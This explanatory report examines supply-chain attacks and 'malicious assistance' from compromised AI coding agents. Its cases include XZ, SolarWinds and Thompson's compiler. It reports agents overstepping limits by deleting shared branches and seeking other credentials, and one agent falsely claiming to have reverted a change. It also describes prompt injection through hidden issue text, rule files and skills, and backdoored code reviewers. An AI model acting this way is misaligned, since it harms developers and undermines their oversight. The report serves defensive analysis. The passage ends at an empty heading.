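# Malicious assistance from AI coding tools, and how approval, merge and deployment pass it along

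## From a developer's request to running software

The software supply chain is everything that contributes to a piece of software before it reaches its users, including the people who write it, their tools, the outside code they build on, the machines that assemble the product and the channels that distribute it. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with one of these contributors instead of attacking the users directly, so the harm arrives inside software that the users had reason to trust. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, define the attack more narrowly, as malicious code placed in outside packages that a project relies on rather than in the project itself. The wider definition is more useful now that AI tools are part of the chain. Gumbley and Ryan, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply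 Chain*, advise teams to vet the files and services that steer an AI coding tool as carefully as they would a library.

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and uses other tools to carry out a developer's request. Such agents came into wide use only during 2025. By the middle of 2026, 90% of professional developers used one at work at least weekly, and 68% daily, according to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which is based on a survey of more than 15,000 of them. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), the same respondents estimated that agents had written about 47% of their previous month's work code from start to finish. JetBrains sells such tools, and other estimates are lower. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in April and found that 59% used agents at work.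 *Agentic Much* (2026) estimates from traces that agents leave in public code that 22% to 29% of 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub had adopted them by February. This figure doesn't contradict the surveys, because it measures the share of projects rather than people.

Several checks stand between a developer's request and the software's users, and three of them matter most. Approval is a person's or program's recorded permission for an action, a file or a release. A merge adds a proposed change to the code that a team shares. Deployment puts the finished software into service. A small, harmless change shows how they fit together. A developer on a team that runs a web application asks a coding agent to add a function that downloads a file from a web address.

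### What the agent reads

The application is stored in a repository, which holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. The developer keeps a copy on a laptop, opens a terminal there and types the request. Suppose the agent is Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. It was the most widely used coding tool in the JetBrains survey, where about 39% of developers had it at work. Claude Code consists of a language model and a harness, the program that gives the model files, prompts for permission and carries out the model's actions. Strictly, the agent is only the model's loop of decisions, as Raschka notes in *Components of A Coding Agent*, but the word usually covers both the model and the harness.

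A model on its own can only produce text. To open a file, it writes a request to the harness, which opens the file and returns the contents. The model then uses the contents to write its next request. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes this process as a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying results, which can chain dozens of actions before the developer types anything more.

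For the download function, gathering context means searching the project for code that already fetches things from the web, opening the likely files and working out where a new helper function belongs. The agent decides which files to open. A good deal of other text reaches the model besides. The harness loads an instruction file, a text file of standing guidance with a name such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in which the team has noted where helper functions go and which command runs the tests. It also lists the available skills. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that extends what an agent can do; in Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* the example is a written routine for checking a change to a web page, so that the agent can do checks a person used to do by hand. The team may have connected an MCP server as well, a program that offers outside tools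 or data to an agent through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Through it the agent might pull up the ticket in which a colleague first asked for the download feature. (Some developers would meet the same agent as an editor extension, an add-on to the program in which they write code, instead of in a terminal.)

The developer wrote one line of all this. The rest came from colleagues, strangers or other software, and it reaches the model in the same stream of text as the request. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the absence of any structural boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. For example, if the agent looks up how to retry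 a failed download, a sentence planted on the help page and addressed to AI tools could redirect its work. With a chatbot, the result would usually be a bad answer that the user can reject, but a coding agent can go on to act on the planted instruction.

### Why it can do what the developer can do

Operating systems mostly grant access by account. By default, a program runs under the account of the person who started it, and so do any programs it starts. The harness is one such program, so when it runs a command for the model, the operating system checks whether the developer's account has permission; the agent has no account of its own. Anthropic tells users in its guide, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Vyskočil and colleagues point out that on a personal laptop this includes access to passwords and other login credentials. Developers' accounts also tend to have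 more access than most people's. Gumbley and Ryan observe that developers need elevated privileges and a lot of freedom to do their jobs, so a compromised assistant could move from the laptop towards production systems, the machines that serve real users.

An agent needs to run the tests to find out whether the download function works, and if it could not install anything, it would stop at the first missing package. Vyskočil and colleagues, who want agents to work for long stretches without supervision, propose keeping these abilities but running the agent in a container, a separate environment on the same machine that holds only what the task needs. Other teams run their agents on remote machines. But an agent that a developer starts in the usual way on a laptop has the developer's rights.

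### The permission prompt

The agent now proposes a short function and a test for it. It also proposes using an existing package to retry failed downloads instead of writing that logic itself. The package would become a dependency, which is outside code that the project needs to work. It would come from a package registry, a catalogue from which developers' tools fetch packages by name. The main registry for the programming language JavaScript is npm. Packages have dependencies of their own, so requesting one can bring in a dozen.

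Both the edits and the installation can require approval. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness asks the user before file edits and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Anthropic's documentation shows an example prompt for running a project's tests. It displays a brief description, "Run the test suite", and the command, `npm test`. The user can allow the command once, allow it and not be asked again, switch to automatic review, or refuse. A prompt for the installation would look much the same, with a description and a command, and would not show the code inside the package.

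If the developer chooses not to be asked again, the harness saves an allow rule, which lets matching commands run without asking. For shell commands, the harness normally saves the rule in a settings file in the repository, so it also applies to later sessions there. The harness, not the model, enforces these rules. According to Anthropic, an instruction file can influence what the model tries to do but cannot change what the harness permits.

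Often no person answers at all. Commands that only read, such as one that lists the files in a folder, generally run without a prompt. And in current versions of Claude Code, sessions in the terminal start by default in what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which a classifier, a program that sorts actions by risk, reviews most of them in the background and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the developer. So the decision about the retry package may fall to the developer, to a rule the developer saved three weeks ago or to the classifier. (A person who does answer may of course do it carelessly.)

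If the answer is yes, the harness makes the edits and installs the package. The agent then runs the test, which fails because of a mistyped file path. The agent corrects the path, runs the test again, and reports that the function is ready.

### Commit, review and merge

So far the change exists on one laptop. The developer looks over the edited lines and commits them with Git, the usual program for recording changes. A commit is a recorded set of changes with an author, a message and an identifier that Git computes from the contents. The agent will also make the commit if the developer asks, and Claude Code normally adds a line that credits the AI as co-author. Researchers can use such marks to count AI-attributed work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that, in projects with at least one marked commit, the AI-attributed share of activity, excluding bots, rose from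 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% by March 2026. Developers can switch the credit line off, so the real share in those projects is probably higher.

The developer then sends the commit to a site such as GitHub, where the team keeps its shared copy of the repository, and opens a pull request. This is a proposal to add the commit to the shared code. Its page, where colleagues can discuss the proposal, shows the changed lines, a description that the agent may have written, and the results of automated tests. A colleague reviews the change. For the download function, the reviewer has perhaps twenty new lines of code to read, plus the test, a new entry in the list of dependencies, and a longer file in which the package tool records the exact version of everything it installed.

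The reviewer usually has neither the agent's conversation with the developer nor the list of commands that ran on the laptop. For this reason, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) treats code review and action approval as separate forms of assurance. A command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a secret, without leaving a trace in the resulting code. If the agent had copied a password while it worked on the download function, the pull request could look exactly as it does now.

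After a favourable review, the change still has to be merged into the shared code. Most hosting sites let a team set merge rules, such as requiring approval from someone other than the author and requiring the tests to pass. The site checks these rules against its records of who approved the change, which commit the approval refers to, which tests ran and what the results were. When the records satisfy the rules, a team member presses the merge button or the site merges the change automatically, and the download function becomes part of the code everyone on the team works from.

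### Build and deployment

The merge starts the CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery or deployment) pipeline, a series of automated steps that test, build, publish and deploy code. A file in the repository usually lists the steps, so somebody who can change the repository can often change the pipeline too.

The pipeline first runs automated tests on the merged code, using a machine it sets up for the purpose. These tests have usually run once already, on the pull request. The program that runs them uses only the code and the tests to determine whether they pass. In this case the test downloads a small file and compares it with the expected contents, so a function that downloads the file correctly will pass even if it also does something else.

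The build turns the source code into an artifact, the finished file or bundle that a computer will run. The pipeline fetches the dependencies from the registry again, including the package that retries downloads, and combines them with the team's own code. The build succeeds if they are compatible. The pipeline then signs the artifact by using a secret key to compute a digital signature from its exact contents. Anyone with the matching public key can later confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the artifact and that it has not changed since, but not that the download function works well or is safe.

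Publication puts the signed artifact where others can fetch it. This team publishes to a private registry, and its own servers pull from there. If the team had released its code as a public package, other projects could now add it as a dependency, and the download function would enter their supply chains just as the retry package entered this team's.

The last step is deployment, when the servers replace the version they are running with the new one. In some organisations the pipeline deploys automatically if the commit came from the shared code, the tests passed and the signature is valid. In others a release manager has to confirm the deployment, based on a version number, a list of merged changes and a list of passed checks. Some pipelines also use AI agents, though this is still less common than using AI to write code. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are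 here!* (2026), 20% of those who develop with AI used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, compared with 67% who used it to generate code in areas they already knew.

A few minutes later, a user who has never heard of the team's coding agent pastes a web address into the application, and the new function downloads the file at that address.

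## The older threat: malicious code that looks like ordinary code

The checks on the download function covered some twenty lines of code, a list of dependencies and a finished bundle. The older threat to the software supply chain is harmful code placed where people expect harmless code. It can be a single line, a file, a package or a binary (a program in the form that a computer runs directly). If somebody had hidden code that steals passwords in the package that retries downloads, the package would have kept its ordinary name, and the developer could have approved it, the team merged it and the pipeline deployed it.

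Attackers have many ways to get malicious code into an open-source package (one whose code anyone may read and reuse), which then runs in somebody else's project. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) lists 107 of these and links them to 94 real incidents. An update, *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues, 2023), raised the count to 117. One route goes through the tools that a project's maintainers use, for example an infected editor extension. The taxonomy treats this as the same attack one step earlier, since the extension is itself software in which somebody has placed malicious code.

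Malicious code can arrive through a lookalike package, a hijacked legitimate package, a change from a trusted contributor, or tampering during the build. Different people are in a position to notice each of these.

### Lookalike and hijacked packages

A lookalike package has a name that people mistake for that of a trusted package. The attacker may misspell the real name, reorder its words or add the name of a well-known company. This takes little effort because the attacker doesn't need access to the real project. The earliest case that Ladisa and colleagues found dates from 2017, when somebody uploaded packages to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, under names close to those of popular projects. A master's thesis had described the method a year earlier.

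The developer who chooses the package has the best chance of noticing the wrong one, by comparing its name with the intended name. *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a newer variant that involves no typing mistake. In "slopsquatting", attackers register a package name that an AI coding assistant has made up. The next developer who follows the same recommendation installs the attacker's package and has no genuine package to compare it with.

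Attackers typically hijack a package by taking over a maintainer's account and publishing a malicious version, which users receive as a routine update. This kind of takeover is the second most common route in the 2023 taxonomy, after misspelled names. Because the package's name hasn't changed, checking it doesn't help, and somebody has to examine the new version or the account that published it.

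### A trusted contributor: XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of open-source compression tools. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 packages used it in Debian and Ubuntu, two Linux distributions (operating systems assembled from thousands of separate projects). One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had long maintained it. In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending small improvements.

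*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how other accounts, probably fakes, then complained that Collin was too slow and pressed for a new maintainer. Collin answered that XZ was an unpaid hobby project and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could add changes directly to the shared code, and built a release for the first time in March 2023.

Most of Jia Tan's help was real. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, classified every line that Jia Tan changed and found more documentation and translation than program code. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's changes reasonably well. Only eight commits in 2.6 years of activity turned out to be malicious, all from 2024. The 2022 taxonomy leaves out attackers who are already maintainers of the project they attack, but Jia Tan started as an outsider and became a maintainer by doing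 maintenance work.

The attack added a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, in two parts. Most of the code was in the repository, inside files that looked like test data. A compression project needs odd and damaged compressed files for testing, and nobody can read these as text. The other part was an altered build script that existed only in the release archive, the bundle Jia Tan prepared for distributions to download and build from. Such archives normally contain some files that the repository lacks, so an extra script was not suspicious in itself.

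When a distribution built its package from the archive, the script extracted the hidden code and added it to the compression library. On several distributions, the SSH server, which administrators use to log in to a machine remotely, loaded that library. The attacker could then run commands on the machine without logging in.

A colleague who read the repository would have seen new test files but no script to unpack them. A packager who opened the archive would have had the script, but would have needed to compare it with the standard version to find the alteration. The one visible clue, which Freund (2024) pointed out in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, was that no test in the first backdoored release used the new test files.

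Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins on some Debian test systems were using too much processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and a tool that checks programs for memory errors had also reported problems. Freund first suspected Debian's package, then traced the fault to XZ itself and published the finding on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first backdoored release. Przymus and Durieux credit the discovery partly to luck. The release had reached mainly test versions of the distributions, and they know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

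### Tampering during the build: SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a product that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. According to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), a summary by the US Congress's audit office, Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company's network. The attackers first added test code to Orion as a trial run, then began adding a backdoor in February 2020.

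The attackers inserted the backdoor while Orion was being compiled, so they did not need to change the source code that SolarWinds' developers worked on. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation, explains the method in *SUNSPOT*. A program on a build server detected when the server was compiling Orion, replaced one source file with a version that contained the backdoor, and restored the original when the build had finished. The attackers also took care that the replacement would not cause a build error, because the developers would have investigated one.

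The developers therefore saw clean source code and a successful build. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) documents that the update carried a valid SolarWinds signature and was posted on the company's update site, where customers expected to find it. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, but the attackers chose only some of them to exploit. SolarWinds estimated that number at fewer than 100, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*, which counts nine federal agencies among the victims.

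FireEye, a security company, was one of the victims and discovered the attack. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that the discovery began in November 2020 with an alert about an employee's account. Somebody had registered a second phone to receive login codes without the employee's knowledge. Investigators traced the intrusion back until a SolarWinds server was almost the only lead left. They then decompiled the Orion software, turning the binary back into code a person can read. GBH's *How a Cybersecurity Firm Uncovered the Massive Computer Hack* (2020) reports that the search covered more than 18,000 files, over 4,000 of them executable, and millions of lines of decompiled code.

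In both cases, nobody examined the object closely enough to find the harm until an odd side effect drew attention to it. Two famous cases can't show how often routine inspection works, because attacks that reviewers stop early rarely become famous. But they do show that a thorough search was possible once somebody knew roughly where to look.

### Thompson's compiler

SolarWinds' product contained malicious code that its source code did not. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, had described a more troubling version of this gap in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He considered the compiler, the program that translates source code into a binary. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they need an existing copy of the compiler to build the next one.

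The argument starts from the fact that a program can output a complete copy of its own source code. Such a program can also contain any amount of other material, which it copies along with the rest.

Thompson then shows that a compiler's binary can contain information that is no longer in its source. Suppose the programmers want the compiler to accept a new symbol, `\v`, for the vertical tab character. The old compiler has no rule for the symbol, so they write the character's number, 11, into the new compiler's source and build it. The resulting compiler accepts `\v`, so they can replace the number in the source with the symbol itself. Every later compiler built from that source still translates `\v` to 11, because the compiler that built it does.

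An attacker can use the same method to preserve something harmful:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler that recognises the Unix login program. Whenever the compiler translates that program, it adds a second password that always works. The login program's source stays clean, but anybody who reads the compiler's source will find the addition.
2. The attacker adds more code, which recognises the compiler's own source. Whenever the compiler translates a new version of itself, it puts both additions into the result. This is where the self-copying program comes in.
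3. The attacker builds this compiler once, installs the binary as the official version, and deletes both additions from the source.

From then on, the source code of both the login program and the compiler is clean. A suspicious programmer who rebuilds both from source still gets the backdoor, because the installed compiler binary does the rebuilding.

Thompson's moral was, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this is impractical, because almost nobody writes their own compiler, and Thompson added that the same attack would work through an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode. The lecture's subtitle is more practical, suggesting that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. A programmer can check source code by reading it, but a tool made by somebody else determines what that source becomes, so confidence in the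 result depends partly on the toolmaker. Trust in people can fail too, as it did with XZ Utils, even though Collin had more than a year of good work on which to base his trust. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) applies Thompson's question to AI coding agents that modify themselves.

Thompson did not invent the attack. He credited it to an Air Force report on Multics, an earlier operating system. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) identifies the report as a 1974 study by Paul Karger and Roger Schell.

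### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's dissertation also contains the best-known reply to Thompson, diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler to test whether a suspect compiler's binary matches its source. In the simplest case, the makers of the suspect compiler, A, built it by compiling its source code, s, with an earlier copy of A. The tester has another compiler, T, from a different origin.

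The test has two stages. T compiles s to produce a new compiler, B, and B then compiles s to produce C. The tester compares C with A, bit for bit. Comparing B with A would be inconclusive, because even two compilers free of malicious code can translate the same source into different binaries.

If A does only what s specifies, A and B behave in the same way, even though they are different binaries. Given the same source, they should produce the same output, so C should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's additions, C will differ from A, because T built B from clean source and so neither B nor C has the additions. The comparison therefore tests whether A = (T(s))(s), where T(s) is the compiler that T produces from s.

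Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including a small one that had been deliberately corrupted and GCC, a large compiler in industrial use. Applying the method to GCC took persistence. Wheeler's acknowledgements mention many attempts that should have worked but didn't, and someone had to explain each failure.

The proof assumes that T translates s correctly and does not contain the same hidden additions. The suspect compiler must also give the same output every time, so one that writes the current time into its output can fail the comparison even if it contains nothing malicious. For some languages a suitable second compiler is hard to find, and the processor and operating system beneath both compilers could also be compromised. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so the test will still pass if somebody has written a backdoor into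 s.

Even so, the method considerably weakens Thompson's conclusion. A user no longer has to rely on trust alone in whoever made A, because an attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in matching ways, which is much harder than corrupting one.

### What each defence assumes

Review, scanning, signing and reproducible builds each depend on having something to inspect or compare, and on an assumption about it.

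Code review depends on people being able to read the code and on that same code being what runs. At XZ, the test files were unreadable and the release archive differed from the repository. At SolarWinds, the server compiled a different file from the one developers could read. More reviewers would not have helped unless they looked at other things. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) suggests that a release like XZ's should need approval from two of three parties, such as the project's maintainer, a distribution's maintainer and an outside auditor. An attacker would then have to steal a second party's key or get that party to approve the release. The proposal is a theoretical analysis, and a second approver could also have missed XZ's altered script.

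A malware scanner relies on harmful code being present and recognisable in what it scans. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* cites an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, which found that the XZ backdoor was hard for ordinary scanners to detect because the build process assembled it.

Signing works only if the key holder signs the right object. SolarWinds itself signed the compromised Orion updates. Jia Tan was a legitimate publisher of XZ, and, as *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* observes, Jia Tan's own key would have signed the malicious release. A signature would have exposed an outsider who swapped the file on the download site, but neither attack worked that way.

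A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and settings gets exactly the same binary. Independent parties can then build the software themselves and compare results. This defence assumes that the source is sound and that at least one of the builds is clean. It suits the SolarWinds attack well, because if Orion had been reproducible, a build from the same source on an uncompromised machine would have differed from the published one. Reproducible builds would have helped less against the XZ backdoor, because everyone who built the package from the same archive under the same conditions would have got the same backdoor. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the altered script, but only among many legitimate differences. After the discovery, the distribution Arch Linux began to build XZ from the repository instead.

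A simple rebuild doesn't expose Thompson's attack either, because everyone who uses the corrupt compiler gets the same corrupt result. Diverse double-compiling is in effect a reproducible build that also uses a different compiler.

Some defences don't depend on recognising malicious code. Ladisa and colleagues ranked 33 safeguards using 17 experts' ratings of their usefulness and cost. The top one was protecting the main line of a project's code against unauthorised changes. The second was removing unused dependencies, which leaves fewer places to hide malicious code. The third was version pinning, which means staying on a chosen version of a dependency until somebody decides to change it.

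### The older threat in 2026

In March 2026, attackers deceived a maintainer of axios, a JavaScript library with more than 100 million downloads a week, and published an update that contained malicious code. Organisations that automatically fetched the newest version received it. AWS links this attack to the hijacking of two other npm packages, debug and chalk, in September 2025, and to a smaller operation in March 2026 that looks like a rehearsal. It attributes all three to one North Korean group, with medium confidence. The security company Wiz, whose figures AWS cites, found that the debug and chalk attack affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

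AWS also reports, based on what its own analysts have seen, that some attackers now publish a useful package and maintain it properly for weeks or months before misusing it, much as Jia Tan did. In other cases it describes, the package itself contains no malicious code but loads a file from a server that the attacker controls. Reviews and scans find nothing wrong until the attacker changes that file, which can make every installed copy harmful at once without a new release. AWS sells a scanning service and publishes no counts, so its report is better evidence that these methods exist than of how common they are.

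Generative AI has made malicious code easier to disguise. Malicious packages were often recognizable by their broken language, thin documentation or code copied from earlier attacks. Attackers can now generate clean, well-commented code with convincing documentation and a plausible change history, and they can make each copy different.

Attackers have also begun to split malicious code across several packages. AWS describes attacks in which one package holds encrypted data that looks like a settings file, another can decrypt it, and a third, often published later, runs the result. A scanner that examines the packages one at a time finds nothing malicious in any of them.

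## What malicious assistance is, and why it looks like help

Malicious code that an attacker splits across three packages is still malicious code once the packages run together. Suppose instead that every package is sound but the coding agent that writes the download function is compromised. A compromised tool is an AI tool whose behaviour an outsider can steer through its code, its instructions, what it reads or its model. The agent still writes a function that downloads files, but its help comes with something that benefits the outsider, such as a weak line in the function or a command that the agent runs while testing it.

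Malicious assistance is help that meets three conditions:

1. It answers a real request.
2. It passes the test that the requester is likely to apply.
3. It serves an outsider's harmful aim.

The requester is usually a developer but can be a team that has an AI tool review every pull request. An outsider is anyone whose aims the requester has not agreed to serve, sometimes including the tool's maker. The definition doesn't mention harmful code because malicious assistance may not involve any.

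### What each condition rules out

An AI agent that does only an attacker's task, and not the one it was asked to do, has simply been hijacked. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub for text that the site does not display but that an AI agent receives. (An issue is a bug report or request that anyone can post on a public project.) One issue from July 2026 looks like an ordinary bug report about Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal. Its hidden text instructs the project's own AI agent, which looks for duplicate reports, to copy a secret access token to a place from which it could leak, and gives it no other task. An agent that obeyed would stop looking for duplicates, which might make a maintainer suspicious.

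In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking to measure how much of the user's work agents still complete under different attacks. Under ordinary prompt injection, the agents completed only 11.4% of what the users had asked for. When an intermediary altered the model's answers on their way to the agent, the figure was 50.3%, and the attacker's action succeeded in 72.5% of cases. The researchers point out that users would notice an attack that ruined their task.

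If sabotaged code fails the requester's test, it gets caught. A developer would reject a download function that returned the wrong file, for example. But developers check code in different ways. Among the 203 developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% compared an agent's output with the requirements and 56% inspected the changed lines, while 38% relied on automated tests and 21% on another developer. A developer who only runs the tests could accept a weak line that someone who reads every change would reject. The definition of malicious assistance depends on the victim's habits because the attacker has to satisfy the checks that somebody will actually make.

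Luo and colleagues use a stricter version of this condition. Let *c* be the action that the model produced and *c′* the action that the agent carries out, and let *r* and *r′* be the complete responses that contain them. Their attack succeeds if

exec(*c′*) ≠ exec(*c*) and view(*r′*) ≈ view(*r*),

where exec is what happens when the agent acts, and view is everything the developer inspects afterwards. In words, the altered response has a different effect but looks much the same. Malicious assistance doesn't have to go that far, since help can pass a developer's test without resembling an honest answer in every respect.

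Without the outsider's aim, the definition would include a lot of ordinary bad code. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave security-related coding tasks to seven agent programs and examined 1,030 runs. In 170 of them, they confirmed that the code passed the functional checks but contained a vulnerability, though no attacker was involved. One agent had to repair code that built a system command from a user's input. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous command, and the tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. All seven programs ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rate is a poor guide to current agents.

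Nakibly and Babo also define an attack by whom it harms, so they count hidden text as an attack if it is meant to turn somebody else's agent against the people who run it. By this standard, only 43 of the 2,281 hidden messages they confirmed in issues, pull requests and comments were attacks. About two thirds were notes that projects used to coordinate their own agents. A project that tells its own agent to skip an issue is configuring it, but it is an attack when a stranger gets that agent to skip a security check. Vyskočil and colleagues similarly argue that OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, can act like a loyal servant or like a backdoor, which are technically the same and differ only in the presumed intentions.

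### Help that leaves a trace in the code

A compromised tool can do harm through any help it gives: the code it writes, the dependencies it chooses, the settings it changes, the commands it runs, the explanations it offers and the verdicts it reaches on other people's work. Only some of these leave signs in the final code that a later investigator could find.

The most obvious form of malicious assistance is the code that a tool writes. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues used a relay, a service that forwards messages between an agent and the company that runs the model, to change the code in the model's answers. The agents tried 100 programming problems with each of five models and passed the public tests on 62.4% of them, compared with 65.4% without the attack. Of the solutions that passed during the attack, 99.7% contained the weakness that the relay had introduced, while none of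 the solutions produced without the attack did. Luo and colleagues conclude that nothing a developer routinely inspects reveals the tampering. This seems too strong for the changed lines, because a reviewer who knows that kind of flaw could find it there.

An agent can also write sound code but choose a bad dependency. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes an attack through a rule file, another name for an instruction file. When a task would normally call for a legitimate package, the altered file leads the agent to import the attacker's package instead. The attacker doesn't need to know the task in advance. The name of the attacker's package appears in the code and usually in the list of dependencies, where it looks like any other technical choice.

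The bad advice can come from a legitimate company's documentation rather than from an attacker. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports that researchers searched the websites of defence contractors and other large companies for documentation meant for AI tools. On 120 sites, the documentation pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published test packages that contacted their server when run. The first contact came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen followed. Coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, were involved in the installations.

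In this case, an agent that recommends the package while its name is unregistered is only repeating a vendor's error. The same recommendation, based on the same page, becomes malicious assistance once an attacker registers the name.

A changed setting appears in the pull request along with the code if it is in a file that the team shares, but many settings belong to a laptop or a cloud account and don't appear there. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, lists disabling logs, adding a login key that will keep working later, and altering the agent's own permissions among the changes that the classifier should block. A colleague who reviews the download function would see none of these unless the affected file were in the repository.

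### Help that leaves the code clean

A command may leave no trace in the code, as in the earlier example of the copied password. *Trojan Horse* (2026) describes a test repository in which an agent makes the fix that the developer asked for, then starts the program to check that it works. Starting the program also runs code hidden elsewhere in the repository, which sends out sensitive data seconds before the program announces that it is ready. The agent sees the announcement and finishes the task. Its own change is harmless, so a reviewer who looks only at that change will find nothing wrong. (The hidden code was in the repository before the developer asked for anything, beside a made-up audit record that suggested somebody had already approved it.)

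*Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a variation on this that uses skills. The attacker takes a harmless skill and, without changing its code, adds text to its documentation that leads the agent to modify the code before running it. Someone who inspected only the published program files would find nothing wrong, but a careful reader of the documentation might notice the added text.

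An explanation may exist only in the conversation between the developer and the agent. If the agent says a security warning is a known false alarm, the developer may dismiss the warning and leave the code unchanged. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% of developers focused on understanding the approach behind a change when they reviewed it. A developer who gets that understanding from the agent is using the agent's own explanation to check its work.

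A false review verdict can do harm without changing the code under review. The vulnerability may even be somebody's innocent mistake, since the attacker only needs it to pass review. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) considers an assistant that looks for vulnerabilities as usual but answers "safe" whenever the code contains an odd piece of syntax chosen by the attacker. Attackers can also influence the verdict from outside the reviewing tool. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) got AI reviewers to accept known vulnerabilities in 32 of 33 cases by refining the pull requests' descriptions of the changes.

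### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, an honest mistake, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

An overeager agent understands the goal and tries to help, but does more than the user would allow. Anthropic gives examples from a log of its own incidents. In one, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a repository), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on the laptop. In another, an agent hit a login error and started looking for other credentials instead of asking for permission. An agent that makes an honest mistake misjudges the consequences of its actions, for instance because it believes that a shared system exists only for testing. Neither kind of agent is serving the aims of someone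 outside the conversation.

A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Its help could answer the request, pass the test and still be harmful, so it is closer to malicious assistance than a mistake is. In malicious assistance, the goal is an outsider's. The model's help would therefore qualify if an outsider had trained the goal into it, because the outsider would be steering the tool through the model. Anthropic wrote in March that it was not seeing misaligned models of this kind in practice, though it evaluates each model for the problem before release.

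The remaining reason on the list, prompt injection, is the only one that involves an outsider. It partly overlaps with malicious assistance. Anthropic describes prompt injection as redirecting the agent from the user's task to the attacker's, while malicious assistance requires the tool to carry out both. Malicious assistance can also occur when the model has made no bad decision. In the relay experiments, the model gave an honest answer and the relay changed it.

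Anthropic points out that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. The reason for the action matters more afterwards. A developer can respond to an honest mistake by repairing the damage and perhaps writing a clearer instruction, but after malicious assistance somebody also has to find out what steered the tool and check everything else it did in the meantime.

Malicious assistance will often be hard to tell from ordinary failure, because agents fail in similar ways without an attacker. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 reports from the GitHub pages of AI coding tools and models for harm during ordinary use. They confirmed 547 cases and rated 326 of them high or critical in severity. In one case, a developer asked an agent to add new code without touching what was already there. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, then falsely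 claimed to have undone the change. In another, an agent presented code as ready for production although it contained 16 serious vulnerabilities. Because people chose which problems to report, these cases can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. They suggest, however, that a developer who comes across malicious assistance will probably mistake it for a familiar kind of failure.

Ordinary malware packaged as an AI tool is easier to distinguish from malicious assistance. A fake coding assistant that steals passwords as soon as someone installs it needs no AI. The promise of help persuades the victim to install it, but the theft would succeed even if the program never answered a request. This malware belongs with the older threat of lookalike packages.

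### A download function that skips certificate checking

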